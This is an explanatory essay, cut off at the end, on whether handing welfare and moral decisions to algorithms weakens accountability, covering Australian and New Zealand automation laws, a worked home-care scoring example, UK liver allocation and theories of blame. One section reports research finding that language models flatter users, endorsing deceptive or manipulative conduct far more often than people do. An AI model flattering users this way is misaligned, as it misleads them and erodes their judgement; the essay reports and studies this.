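# Does delegating moral and welfare decisions to algorithms erode accountability and public control?

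## What is delegated, and what accountability requires

Governments, employers, insurers and schools use algorithms to help decide who gets home care, a welfare benefit, a job, a grade or a medical treatment. An algorithm here means any procedure that a computer follows to turn information about a person into a score, a ranking or a decision. Delegation means letting such a procedure advise on, narrow the options for, or make a decision that a person or body would otherwise make. These decisions are partly factual (can this man wash himself?) and partly moral (how badly off must he be before others pay for help?). Critics argue that delegating them lets the people in charge escape responsibility and leaves the public unable to change the results. Defenders reply that a written rule is more consistent than human discretion and easier to inspect, and that a legislature can always name someone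 to answer for it.

In 2026 two parliaments passed laws that bear on this dispute. Australia's law concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The scheme had 774,456 participants at the end of March, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Most of the bill was meant to slow the scheme's growth, but one part lets the chief executive of the agency that runs it arrange for computer programs to make "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement, or forming a state of mind (the legal term used for provisions that apply once the chief executive "is satisfied" of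 something). Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day, as the NDIS (2026) announced. Under the bill as introduced, the automation part would have started a week after signing.

The mechanism is narrower than the definition suggests. Before a program may make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must write a "standard operating procedure instrument", in effect a decision tree that sets out when the answer is always yes and when it is always no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to ascertain, and any case that fits no branch goes to a person. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing gives the example of a cheap piece of assistive equipment that is on a pre-approved list, under a cost ceiling and consistent with the participant's plan. The provisions open to automation from the start mostly concern payment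 claims, of which the agency already handles over 660,000 a day. The minister can add more provisions. Age and residency checks are under consideration, and the department has left open how much of the new planning process, which sets people's budgets, will be automated.

New Zealand moved faster, holding the first and third readings of its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on the same day, 29 May 2026. New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records the royal assent on 4 June. The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), describes a general power to approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under any specified provision of the benefits law. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026), the Green Party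 took this to cover "any and all decisions on benefits", which overstates it a little because the power reaches only the specified provisions. The minister, Louise Upston, said in New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that automation would apply to straightforward decisions that need no discretion. That is how the government means to use the power, but the power as the ministry summarised it is wider. The Privacy Commissioner's office told the ministry that the general power still worried it, even with stronger safeguards.

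### Degrees of delegation

Algorithms vary in how much of a decision they take over. Some only advise, or select cases for a person to review. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for a Targeted Case Review. The department told IBTimes UK that staff make every decision on the selected claims, and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential so that fraudsters cannot work around them (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

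Selection can harm people even when a person makes the decision afterwards. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says 21 per cent of these reviews find a payment error. The figure covers the review programme as a whole rather than the new model's selections, but it means roughly four in five people under review go through an intrusive check of a correct claim. Selection was the decision that mattered for them, and they cannot find out all the reasons for it.

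At the next level of delegation, the algorithm proposes an outcome that stands unless a person changes it. The Australian memorandum describes programs that gather information, do the calculations and recommend a decision to an official, who makes the final decision. How much this differs from full automation depends on how often officials depart from the recommendation, which no statute can determine.

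At the far end, the algorithm makes the decision. The New Zealand ministry defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". Under its plans, the system will continue a benefit at the current rate when the beneficiary confirms that the details on file are correct, and suspend it when the beneficiary does not answer a review in time. Australia's aged-care assessment tool also belongs here because human assessors could not override its classifications, although people collect the data it uses.

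The legal safeguards apply mainly to fully automated decisions. In Australia, an agency generally needs no statutory permission to use a program that only assists a decision-maker, so it could use a tool that recommends decisions without the written arrangement that triggers the duties of publication and notice. In New Zealand, the ministry's standard requires staff to add substantial human involvement wherever they cannot remove bias from an automated process. The ministry notes that the decision then no longer counts as automated, so a system with a known bias could fall outside the new safeguards.

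### Where the moral choice sits

Suppose a council rates each applicant for home care from 0 to 10 on two needs: personal care (washing, dressing, eating) and supervision (how dangerous it is to leave them alone). It multiplies the first rating by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, adds the results, and grants care to anyone who scores 6 or more. These inputs, weights and threshold make up the decision rule.

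Ruth has severe arthritis and a clear mind. She rates 8 for personal care and 4 for supervision. Colin has dementia but is physically strong, and rates 4 for personal care and 8 for supervision. Ruth's score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, and she gets care. Colin's is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, and he does not.

| Weights (personal care / supervision) | Threshold | Ruth | Colin | Who gets care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
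| 0.6 / 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | Ruth |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | Colin |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 | Both |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 | Neither |

Neither person changes from one row to the next. If w is the weight on personal care and the rest goes to supervision, Ruth scores 4 + 4w and Colin 8 − 4w. With the threshold at 6, Ruth gets care whenever w is at least 0.5 and Colin whenever it is at most 0.5. So who gets care depends on whether bodily dependence counts for more than danger, and no medical fact about Ruth or Colin can settle that. The threshold is a separate choice about how much the council will spend and on how many people. Adding the two needs together is also a choice, though an easy one to miss. A council that gave care to anyone with an 8 on either scale would serve both of them.

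In this example, someone set the 0.6, and anyone who sees the rule can ask why. Many of the disputed systems are also written rules, which can do great harm even when it is clear how they work. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the New Zealand ministry ruled out generative AI, despite what the headline might suggest, and the Australian instruments are decision trees. Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme that critics of both laws cite, relied on averaging people's annual income across fortnights.

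With a learned statistical model, developers choose a set of past cases and an outcome to predict, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best predict that outcome. If the council fitted its model to past grants of care, the model would reproduce earlier caseworkers' priorities, including ones that nobody would defend openly. If it used hospital admissions instead, Colin's chances would depend on how well dementia predicts admission, and the council would in effect have decided that the purpose of home care is to keep people out of hospital. Choosing the outcome and the data is still a moral choice, but fewer people think to look for one there.

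Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are even harder to inspect. A council could give one the case notes and a page of instructions and ask for a recommendation. People can read the instructions, but no line in the model states how much weight supervision gets, and differently worded notes about the same man might produce a different answer. The complaint that nobody can inspect the rule is strongest against language models. It is much weaker against a decision tree that an agency keeps secret, because the agency could publish it.

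### From the caseworker to the designer

The political scientists Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis gave the standard account of how automation affects official discretion in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They built on an older idea that policy is partly made by the teachers, police officers and benefit clerks who decide what a general rule means for the person in front of them. Drawing on Dutch student finance and traffic fines, they described two changes. First, clerks began working through each case on a screen, using software with set questions and limited answers. Then the system began processing cases from start to finish. Staff were largely no longer involved in individual cases, and those who remained built software, managed the process or answered queries.

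On their account, discretion passed to the people who turn the statute into code. A statute may use the phrase "living independently", and a programmer or an in-house lawyer has to decide which database record counts as that. A designer who reads the phrase harshly affects everyone, rather than only the people on one clerk's list, and usually without meeting any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) also notes that designers settle ahead of time how decisions will be made and rarely see the effects on individuals.

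The Australian safeguard protects less than it seems to. The department says that "truly discretionary" matters will stay with people, because a program may act only on objective circumstances. But this test applies to the circumstances the program has to check. Whether a wheelchair cushion costs less than a set ceiling is objective, even though the choice of ceiling is not. The invented home-care rule could also pass such a test once an assessor had recorded the ratings, but the choice between Ruth's claim and Colin's would already have been made before the program ran.

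### Responsibility, accountability, liability and control

Arguments about who is to blame when an algorithmic system goes wrong often confuse several ideas. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. Philosophers disagree about the basis of moral responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three conditions in most accounts: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and the law can impose it on an employer who did nothing blameworthy. Control is the power to change the outcome, which takes more than watching. New Zealand's public service union, the PSA, quoted a think tank's warning about systems that "humans supervise rather than truly control" (PSA, 2026).

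Accountability is the fourth, and Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is the one to use. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or ombudsman. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A press release doesn't meet this definition, because nobody can question it. Bovens adds that when an organisation has done something wrong, a forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or the person at the top on behalf of everyone, or each member for their own part.

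In Colin's case, the four may fall to different people, or to nobody. The assessor who entered his ratings helped to cause the refusal and may have foreseen it, but she could not change it, so it would be odd to blame her much. The minister may have to defend the refusal in parliament without ever having heard of the 0.6. If the rule turns out to be unlawful, the council may have to pay. It is also possible that nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. We cannot infer any one of these from the others. A government can always make an official accountable by statute, but that official may have had no real say in the outcome.

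The Australian law takes this statutory route by treating whatever the program does as the act of the chief executive, who may not delegate the powers over automation. In Bovens's terms, the chief executive answers to the forum on behalf of the whole agency. This includes answering for every automated claim, though the chief executive will know almost nothing about any single one.

Public control is different from accountability, because an official can answer faithfully to a minister or an auditor while the people affected have no influence. Public control means that the people governed can find out how decisions are made, contest individual decisions, and change the decision rule.

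The Australian scheme does fairly well on the first. The chief executive must register each decision tree publicly and, under a change described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), publish it seven days before making it. Where the law already requires a notice of a decision, the notice must disclose that a program acted, although the decision remains valid if the agency omits this.

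The parties disagree about how easily people could contest automated decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review. The department answers that existing review rights carry over unchanged, which seems right because the law treats the program's acts as the chief executive's own. Santow has a better case on a narrower point. The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the program acts lawfully, but failing to take them does not invalidate the program's decisions. A participant who challenges a decision must therefore show that the decision itself was wrong, even if nobody tested the software.

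The power to change the rule is the weakest of the three. Parliament can disallow the minister's choice of which further provisions to automate, but not the decision trees, which the law classes as administrative documents. The trees will hold the cost ceilings and the lists.

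## The case for letting an algorithm decide

Defenders of delegation argue that settling cases by discussion is slow, favours people who are good at bargaining, and forces officials to make refusals that most of them would rather avoid. Suppose the council in the home-care example drops its formula and has a panel discuss each application. Colin's daughter, a solicitor, writes four letters and brings a consultant's report, while Ruth has nobody to write for her. The panel meets once a month, so both of them wait, and then one of its members has to tell somebody no. The next month the panel starts again with other applicants. With a formula, the council argues once about whether bodily dependence counts for more than danger, and it can do so before anyone knows who the applicants will be.

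### Painful refusals

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied such refusals in *Tragic Choices* (1978). They distinguished deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who gets it. Kidney dialysis was one of their cases. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle, made up mostly of laypeople, chose which patients got a place on the few machines, considering factors such as jobs, dependants and churchgoing. Press reports caused an outcry, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it.

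Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that every method of choosing who gets a scarce resource offends some value that a society professes. A market favours the rich, a lottery ignores need, and a committee ranks people's worth. Societies therefore switch methods as the problems with each become clear. A formula is attractive because nobody has to rank a patient face to face, and the philosopher John Danaher considers that relief a real benefit. But Calabresi and Bobbitt also give a reason to distrust the relief, which is that people may feel better about a choice because they can no longer see what they have given up. Few people ask why there are so few machines when they are arguing over whether the ranking is fair.

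In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter raised a similar doubt about officials. French state engineers and Victorian actuaries, who were secure in their standing, defended their right to use judgement rather than calculate strictly. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and had powerful opponents, turned cost-benefit analysis into a uniform procedure. Porter concluded that officials turn to numbers when outsiders do not trust them, and he called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". This partly supports using rules, since a uniform method makes it harder to approve a dam as a favour. It also means that an agency may adopt an algorithm to protect itself, whether or not its decisions improve.

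### Conitzer's seven reasons

In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer listed seven reasons for automating and named a risk that comes with each. He did not claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in any of his examples.

| Reason | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A self-driving car must brake or swerve | No inherent limit on the harm, because nobody has time to review the decision |
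| Scale | Millions of choices about whom to show a sensitive advert | Limited, if people regularly review a sample |
| Complex optimisation | Matching donors and patients in a kidney exchange | Limited, because people can compare the result with a human choice |
| Better predictions | Proposing a drug or a treatment | Much higher where people cannot follow the reasons |
| Transparency of process | Allocating organs or housing under a fixed policy | Overruling undoes much of the benefit, but a ban on overruling makes errors more dangerous |
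| Poor human judgement in the moment | Holding back an email that its sender wrote drunk | Higher where nobody can review the decision, limited where another person can check it quickly |
| Economic efficiency | Choosing which callers to a health line reach a person | Limited, if people regularly review decisions |

Kidney exchange is his strongest case. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another such pair, or join a longer ring of swaps. Finding the set of swaps that gives the most transplants is computationally hard, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of pairs. A computer could give a committee a shortlist, but it would need a standard for ranking the sets, so part of the moral reasoning would be done before the committee met. People can still set that standard in advance by deciding how much age or health should count. Conitzer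 and his colleagues have proposed a way to learn such a standard from human feedback.

Transparency of process is harder for defenders of delegation. A fixed policy protects against bias and bribery only if nobody can easily set it aside, but someone must be able to stop it when it goes badly wrong. Conitzer suggests that a supermajority of human judges might be able to overrule it. That would prevent a single corrupt or soft-hearted official from setting the policy aside, but it would be little use to a patient who needs an answer by morning. Several of the other risks he identifies stay small only if people review the decisions properly, so the case for delegation depends more on human review than it first appears.

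### Consistency

Human decisions vary a great deal when they should not. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88 per cent. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call such unwanted variation "noise". They asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

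A fixed formula gives the same output for the same inputs, so it removes this variation. The statistical argument uses an identity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose every applicant should get 20 hours of care a week, but half of the assessors award 14 hours and half award 26. Their bias is zero, their noise is 6, and their mean squared error is 36. A formula that awards everyone 17 hours has a bias of −3 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 9. The formula is much better by this measure, even though it gives everyone too little.

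But the choice of measure is also a moral choice. Squared error treats 3 hours too many as equally bad as 3 hours too few. If only shortfalls matter, the average shortfall is 3 hours either way, because the assessors leave half the applicants 6 hours short and the formula leaves everyone 3 hours short. Consistency then only changes how the shortfall is spread. There is a case for spreading it evenly, but everyone would still get too few hours. The formula is also only as consistent as its inputs, so if assessors rate Ruth's needs differently, the hours it gives her will vary too.

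### Inspection

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument that algorithms can be easier to inspect than people in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). When an employer rejects a candidate, it is hard to find out why, because the manager may lie or may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision. With a trained model, investigators can examine the outcome its designers told it to predict, the information they let it use and the past cases they trained it on. Investigators can also change one fact about a candidate and rerun the model to see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a manager's past decision.

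The four authors accept that their argument holds only if the law makes organisations keep the data and the model and open them to examination. The argument also concerns what an investigator could find, and an applicant who cannot run the model learns nothing from the fact that somebody else could. A test can show that the rule treats two groups differently without settling whether the rule should. Organ allocation is a good case for judging how far this holds in practice, because Britain replaced clinicians' choices with a written score, which outsiders then examined.

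### Who gets the next liver

Before March 2018, a donated liver in the UK usually went first to the transplant centre for the area where the donor died. The centre then chose the patient, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how centres made this choice using their own estimates of need. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this system for livers from donors who died of brain injury, about half of the total. A computer now ranks most adults on the national list and offers each of these livers to a named patient. Centres still choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

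The designers had to choose a goal for the ranking, and the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possibilities. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, although some of them will not live long after a transplant. Ranking by utility prioritises those who will live longest after a transplant, so more of the sickest die waiting. Ranking by benefit is based on the difference that the transplant makes. The designers simulated all three against the old system, and the scheme adopted ranking by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in the simulations, this reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life across the population.

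The resulting Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. One statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant. In simplified form:

benefit = expected time alive in the next five years with this liver − expected time alive in those five years without it

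The five-year limit can change who gets a liver. In an invented example, a man of 65 would live 0.7 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.4 with one, so his score is 3.7. A woman of 30 would live 2.4 years without one and 4.3 with one, so her score is 1.9, and he gets the liver. But with a transplant, he would live 12 years in all and she would live 30. If the score counted all of those years, including hers after the age of 35, his would be 11.3 and hers 27.6, and she would get the liver.

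Seven patient groups made this complaint in April 2025, in a joint statement published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often appears in a person's thirties or forties. The groups said that the limit existed because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. They also quoted modelling in which the score could predict more benefit for older patients below the minimum criteria for listing than for many younger patients with highly urgent disease. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues went further in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, writing that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they became.

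Survival data suggest that a longer horizon in the British score would disadvantage the over-70s most, and that the youngest adults might still rank below people in their fifties. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with patients who did not, over a longer period than the British score uses. Patients aged 18 to 29 gained an average of 4.9 years, those aged 30 to 49 gained 6.4, those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.3, and those over 70 gained 3.7. These averages come from a different model, so they cannot show how a revised British score would rank anyone.

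The scheme also seems to have saved lives, at least at first. Even the patient groups accept that fewer people died waiting. The *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, reports more mixed results. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since it began, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

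### A choice both hidden and discoverable

The score's five-year limit was a choice about age, but it looked like a technical matter for statisticians. Few people would vote for a rule that ignored everything after five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the allocation policy in public, but the patient groups still said that the weight of each factor in the score was unclear to them.

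The written score also made it possible to find the choice, because researchers could put patients' details through the formula and compare the results by age. Nobody could have run that test on the judgement of clinicians at seven centres. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info, which reported in 2023 that they were waiting 156 days longer on average than the over-60s. The old gap came from many separate decisions, so there was no single setting to challenge. According to an article on the BMJ's blog, algorithms in general require people to state their values and how much each should weigh. The liver scheme's designers did state their main value, but its effect on the young became a public issue only after the scheme was running.

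The problem was not fixed quickly once it was found. In 2023, Attia, Rowe and Harrison called for more transparency in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, and the scheme's managers adjusted the score after it had an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. An official review followed in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a late draft of the review, says that it linked longer waits to the weighting of age and recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted factor, introduce an appeals process and provide a tool for calculating scores. Some adjustments that advisers had agreed earlier were not implemented for more than five years.

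Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 critique, would help to lead the changes. So a critic gained influence over the rule about seven years after it took effect. In the meantime, some younger patients relied on the livers that centres still allocate themselves. PSC Support calls this "a lifeline" because clinicians could use their discretion to make up for the score, which is a difficulty for the argument that rules should replace discretion altogether.

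### Where the bargaining goes

The liver scheme also weakens the claim that a rule settles a conflict once. In 2021 statisticians updating the score got unexpected results, and the advisory group agreed to change which years of patient registrations served as the baseline, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* (2021). In 2023, after discussion in two small expert groups, the scheme set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero. About a tenth of the livers that reach the main adult list go by random draw to patients with less common conditions, whom the score does not rank, and someone also had to choose that proportion. Each of these decisions affects who gets a liver, and most patients would never hear of them.

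Accidents at this level also affect everyone at once. NHS Blood and Transplant records that in September 2019 an update for kidneys and pancreases introduced an untested change into the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared in the rankings for eight days before staff removed it. A mistake by one clinician at one centre would have affected fewer people, though it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

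So the bargaining moves to the design of the rule, where fewer people take part, and it starts again with each revision. Influence still counts there, but it works through groups. PSC Support wants the new scheme to give "exception points" to disadvantaged groups of patients, including its own, and it may well be right. But people whose disease has no charity behind it will find it harder to get points. Defenders can answer that an argument about points for a whole disease is at least general and on record, unlike a phone call on behalf of one patient. They can add that designers can open the process to the public. Stanford HAI reports that the rewriting of the US kidney rule from 2003 included several public debates. Even so, a rule settles the conflict only until the next revision, and only among the people who know that a revision is happening.

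### Language models as moral advisers

A scoring algorithm can use only the facts it has fields for, but a language model can read a whole case file and answer in sentences. Some people therefore hope that language models can give advice that is both cheap and sensitive to the particular case. The strongest evidence for that hope concerns how good people think the advice is. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The ratings of correctness were also opinions, since the dilemmas had no agreed answers to check against.

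Readers can also give high ratings to bad advice. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering answers became surer they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also rated the flattering answers as better.

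Asking the same question in two ways can reveal errors in moral advice even when the right answer is unknown. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports this test on GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice changed when the question was reversed. If a model answers "no" both to "Should I report him?" and to "Should I keep quiet about him?", at least one answer is wrong on any moral theory. The human participants did not show this bias, and they preferred inaction less strongly than the models did. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the size of the effects today is uncertain, but the test matters for the consistency argument because it shows that a model's advice can depend on how the question is worded.

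Researchers in Toronto built a simulated liver transplant committee out of several language-model agents. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* reports that the committee accurately identified which patients were likely to benefit. These are factual predictions that later events can prove right or wrong. Their accuracy does not help decide whether benefit should come before need.

### Helping people to bargain

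Language models can also help people reach their own agreement. Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues built such a system at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group, typically about five people, each privately write down their view on a political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting procedure combines the predicted rankings to pick one. The members then criticise that draft, the system revises it, and they vote on the results.

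The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the result does not show that the system beats professionals. Views within groups also moved closer together, by about eight percentage points on average, and a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample gave similar results. The system does not check facts, so a group can agree on a statement based on a factual error. The voting procedure that picks the draft is also a decision rule chosen by the researchers.

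Similar methods have since been used outside the laboratory. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with about 138 people from civil society between April and July 2024. Language models helped draft joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and at least 84 per cent of participants on each side supported every final statement. The participants already worked for peace, so they were more likely to agree than members of the public would be.

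Before setting the 0.6, a council could use a tool of this kind to ask people like Ruth and Colin and their families how to weigh danger against bodily dependence. The council would still have to turn their statement into a number, and it could ignore the statement unless the law required it to take the statement into account.

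## The case that delegation erodes responsibility and public control

Critics of delegation make several arguments, which do not all depend on the same facts. Even if a person is to blame for a bad decision, the public may still be unable to change the rule behind it. Colin, the man with dementia who was refused home care under the council's formula, is a useful test case because that formula is about as simple as an algorithm can be.

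### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the argument about blame its standard form in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while it runs, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully control or foresee its behaviour.
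3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So a learning machine can do harm for which nobody is responsible.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) recount some of his examples in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. A lift that adapts to patterns of use strands an executive, a diagnostic program misdiagnoses many healthy people with lung cancer, and a toy robot injures a child while learning to navigate a new home.

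The argument works only on a demanding reading of its first premise. The toy's maker could not have predicted that this robot would knock over this child, but it could have predicted that a heavy toy with unpredictable movements might knock over a child. If it sold the toy without testing for that risk, it bears substantial responsibility, as Rubel and colleagues point out. Some philosophers go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist.

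The argument fits written rules poorly, even if it holds for robots. Someone at the council chose the 0.6, and anyone could have worked out by hand beforehand that a man with Colin's ratings would score 5.6. The formula does not change while it runs. The same is true of Australia's decision trees and of Robodebt's income averaging. If the designers of such rules did not foresee the harm, it is usually because they did not check for it, which is an ordinary ground for blame.

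Trained models are a middle case. Most stay fixed once an agency starts using them, so developers can test them on thousands of past cases. But nobody chose the weights, and there may be nobody who can explain why a particular applicant scored badly. Matthias's argument would fit best if an agency let a language model decide from the case notes, especially if the supplier kept updating it.

### Many hands

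Responsibility can also be hard to assign when a system does not learn. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The technology ethicist Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died, between 1985 and 1987. Programmers had made errors, but the manufacturer had also removed the hardware safety locks used in earlier models, tested the software badly and responded slowly to reports. Operators had grown used to cryptic error messages and carried on past them.

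Colin was refused care through a similar series of decisions. An assessor rated him, a consultant proposed the weights, a finance officer picked a threshold that fitted the budget, the councillors approved the package and a contractor wrote the code. Each of them can truthfully say that their part alone would not have denied him care.

Some of them may still be responsible. Thompson himself argued that we can judge officials individually by what they contributed and what they knew. The finance officer may have known that a threshold of 6 would exclude people like Colin. Two people can also both be fully to blame for one harm, since one person's blame doesn't reduce the other's.

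The practical difficulty is harder to dismiss, because to judge the finance officer we would need to know what she knew, and large organisations often lose that sort of record. Bureaucracies had this problem long before computers, but automation makes it worse in one respect. Many of the people who shaped the decision did their work years before Colin applied, and some of them worked for suppliers that no parliament can easily question.

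### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that even when nobody knows whom to blame, the blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

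The first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash shows how this can happen. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to act, and Uber's safety case relied on her to do that.

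Benjamin Wagner, whose work Rubel and colleagues discuss, says organisations can put people in this position by giving them too little time to decide, too little training, or so many cases that they stop paying attention. In the home-care example, Colin's assessor is in this position. If Colin wandered onto a road and died, the council could say that the formula had worked as designed and that she should have rated his need for supervision at 10.

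On this argument, a human in the loop can hide responsibility as well as secure it. But this depends on voters, journalists and courts accepting that the assessor is responsible, and they may well blame the council for having the formula at all.

### Agency laundering and the Houston teachers

Elish's crumple zones can form without anyone planning them, but what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering is closer to a trick. In their model case, which doesn't involve a computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but dreads the argument it would cause. So the chair appoints a committee of people known to want the subject gone, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided.

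They set five conditions for laundering and apply them to Houston's school district. The district used EVAAS, a model sold by the software company SAS, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. "Value-added" models like this one predict pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attribute the difference between the predicted and actual results to the teacher.

| Condition | The chair | Houston's school district |
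|---|---|---|
| The agent is morally responsible for some area | The curriculum | Hiring, promoting and dismissing teachers |
| The agent gives something else a causal part in it | The committee | EVAAS |
| The agent credits that thing with qualities such as neutrality or reliability | Implies that the committee will weigh the evidence | Says that EVAAS reliably measures pupils' progress |
| In this way, the agent obscures how far it caused the result | Hides having picked the members for their views | Draws attention away from its choice to dismiss people on this measure |
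| As a result, the agent does not account properly for what happened | Offers the committee's reasons in place of the real ones | Tells teachers that they were ineffective, which the scores do not establish |

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose the chair believes in departmental democracy and appoints an ordinary committee, knowing that most members will vote against the subject anyway. The chair then owes colleagues an explanation for setting up the committee, and they can get one.

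Critics of Houston's teacher scores object that pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association said in 2014 that most studies attribute between 1 and 14 per cent of the variation in test scores to teachers. It was also almost impossible to check a teacher's score, because each one depended on so many others that correcting it would have meant recalculating them all.

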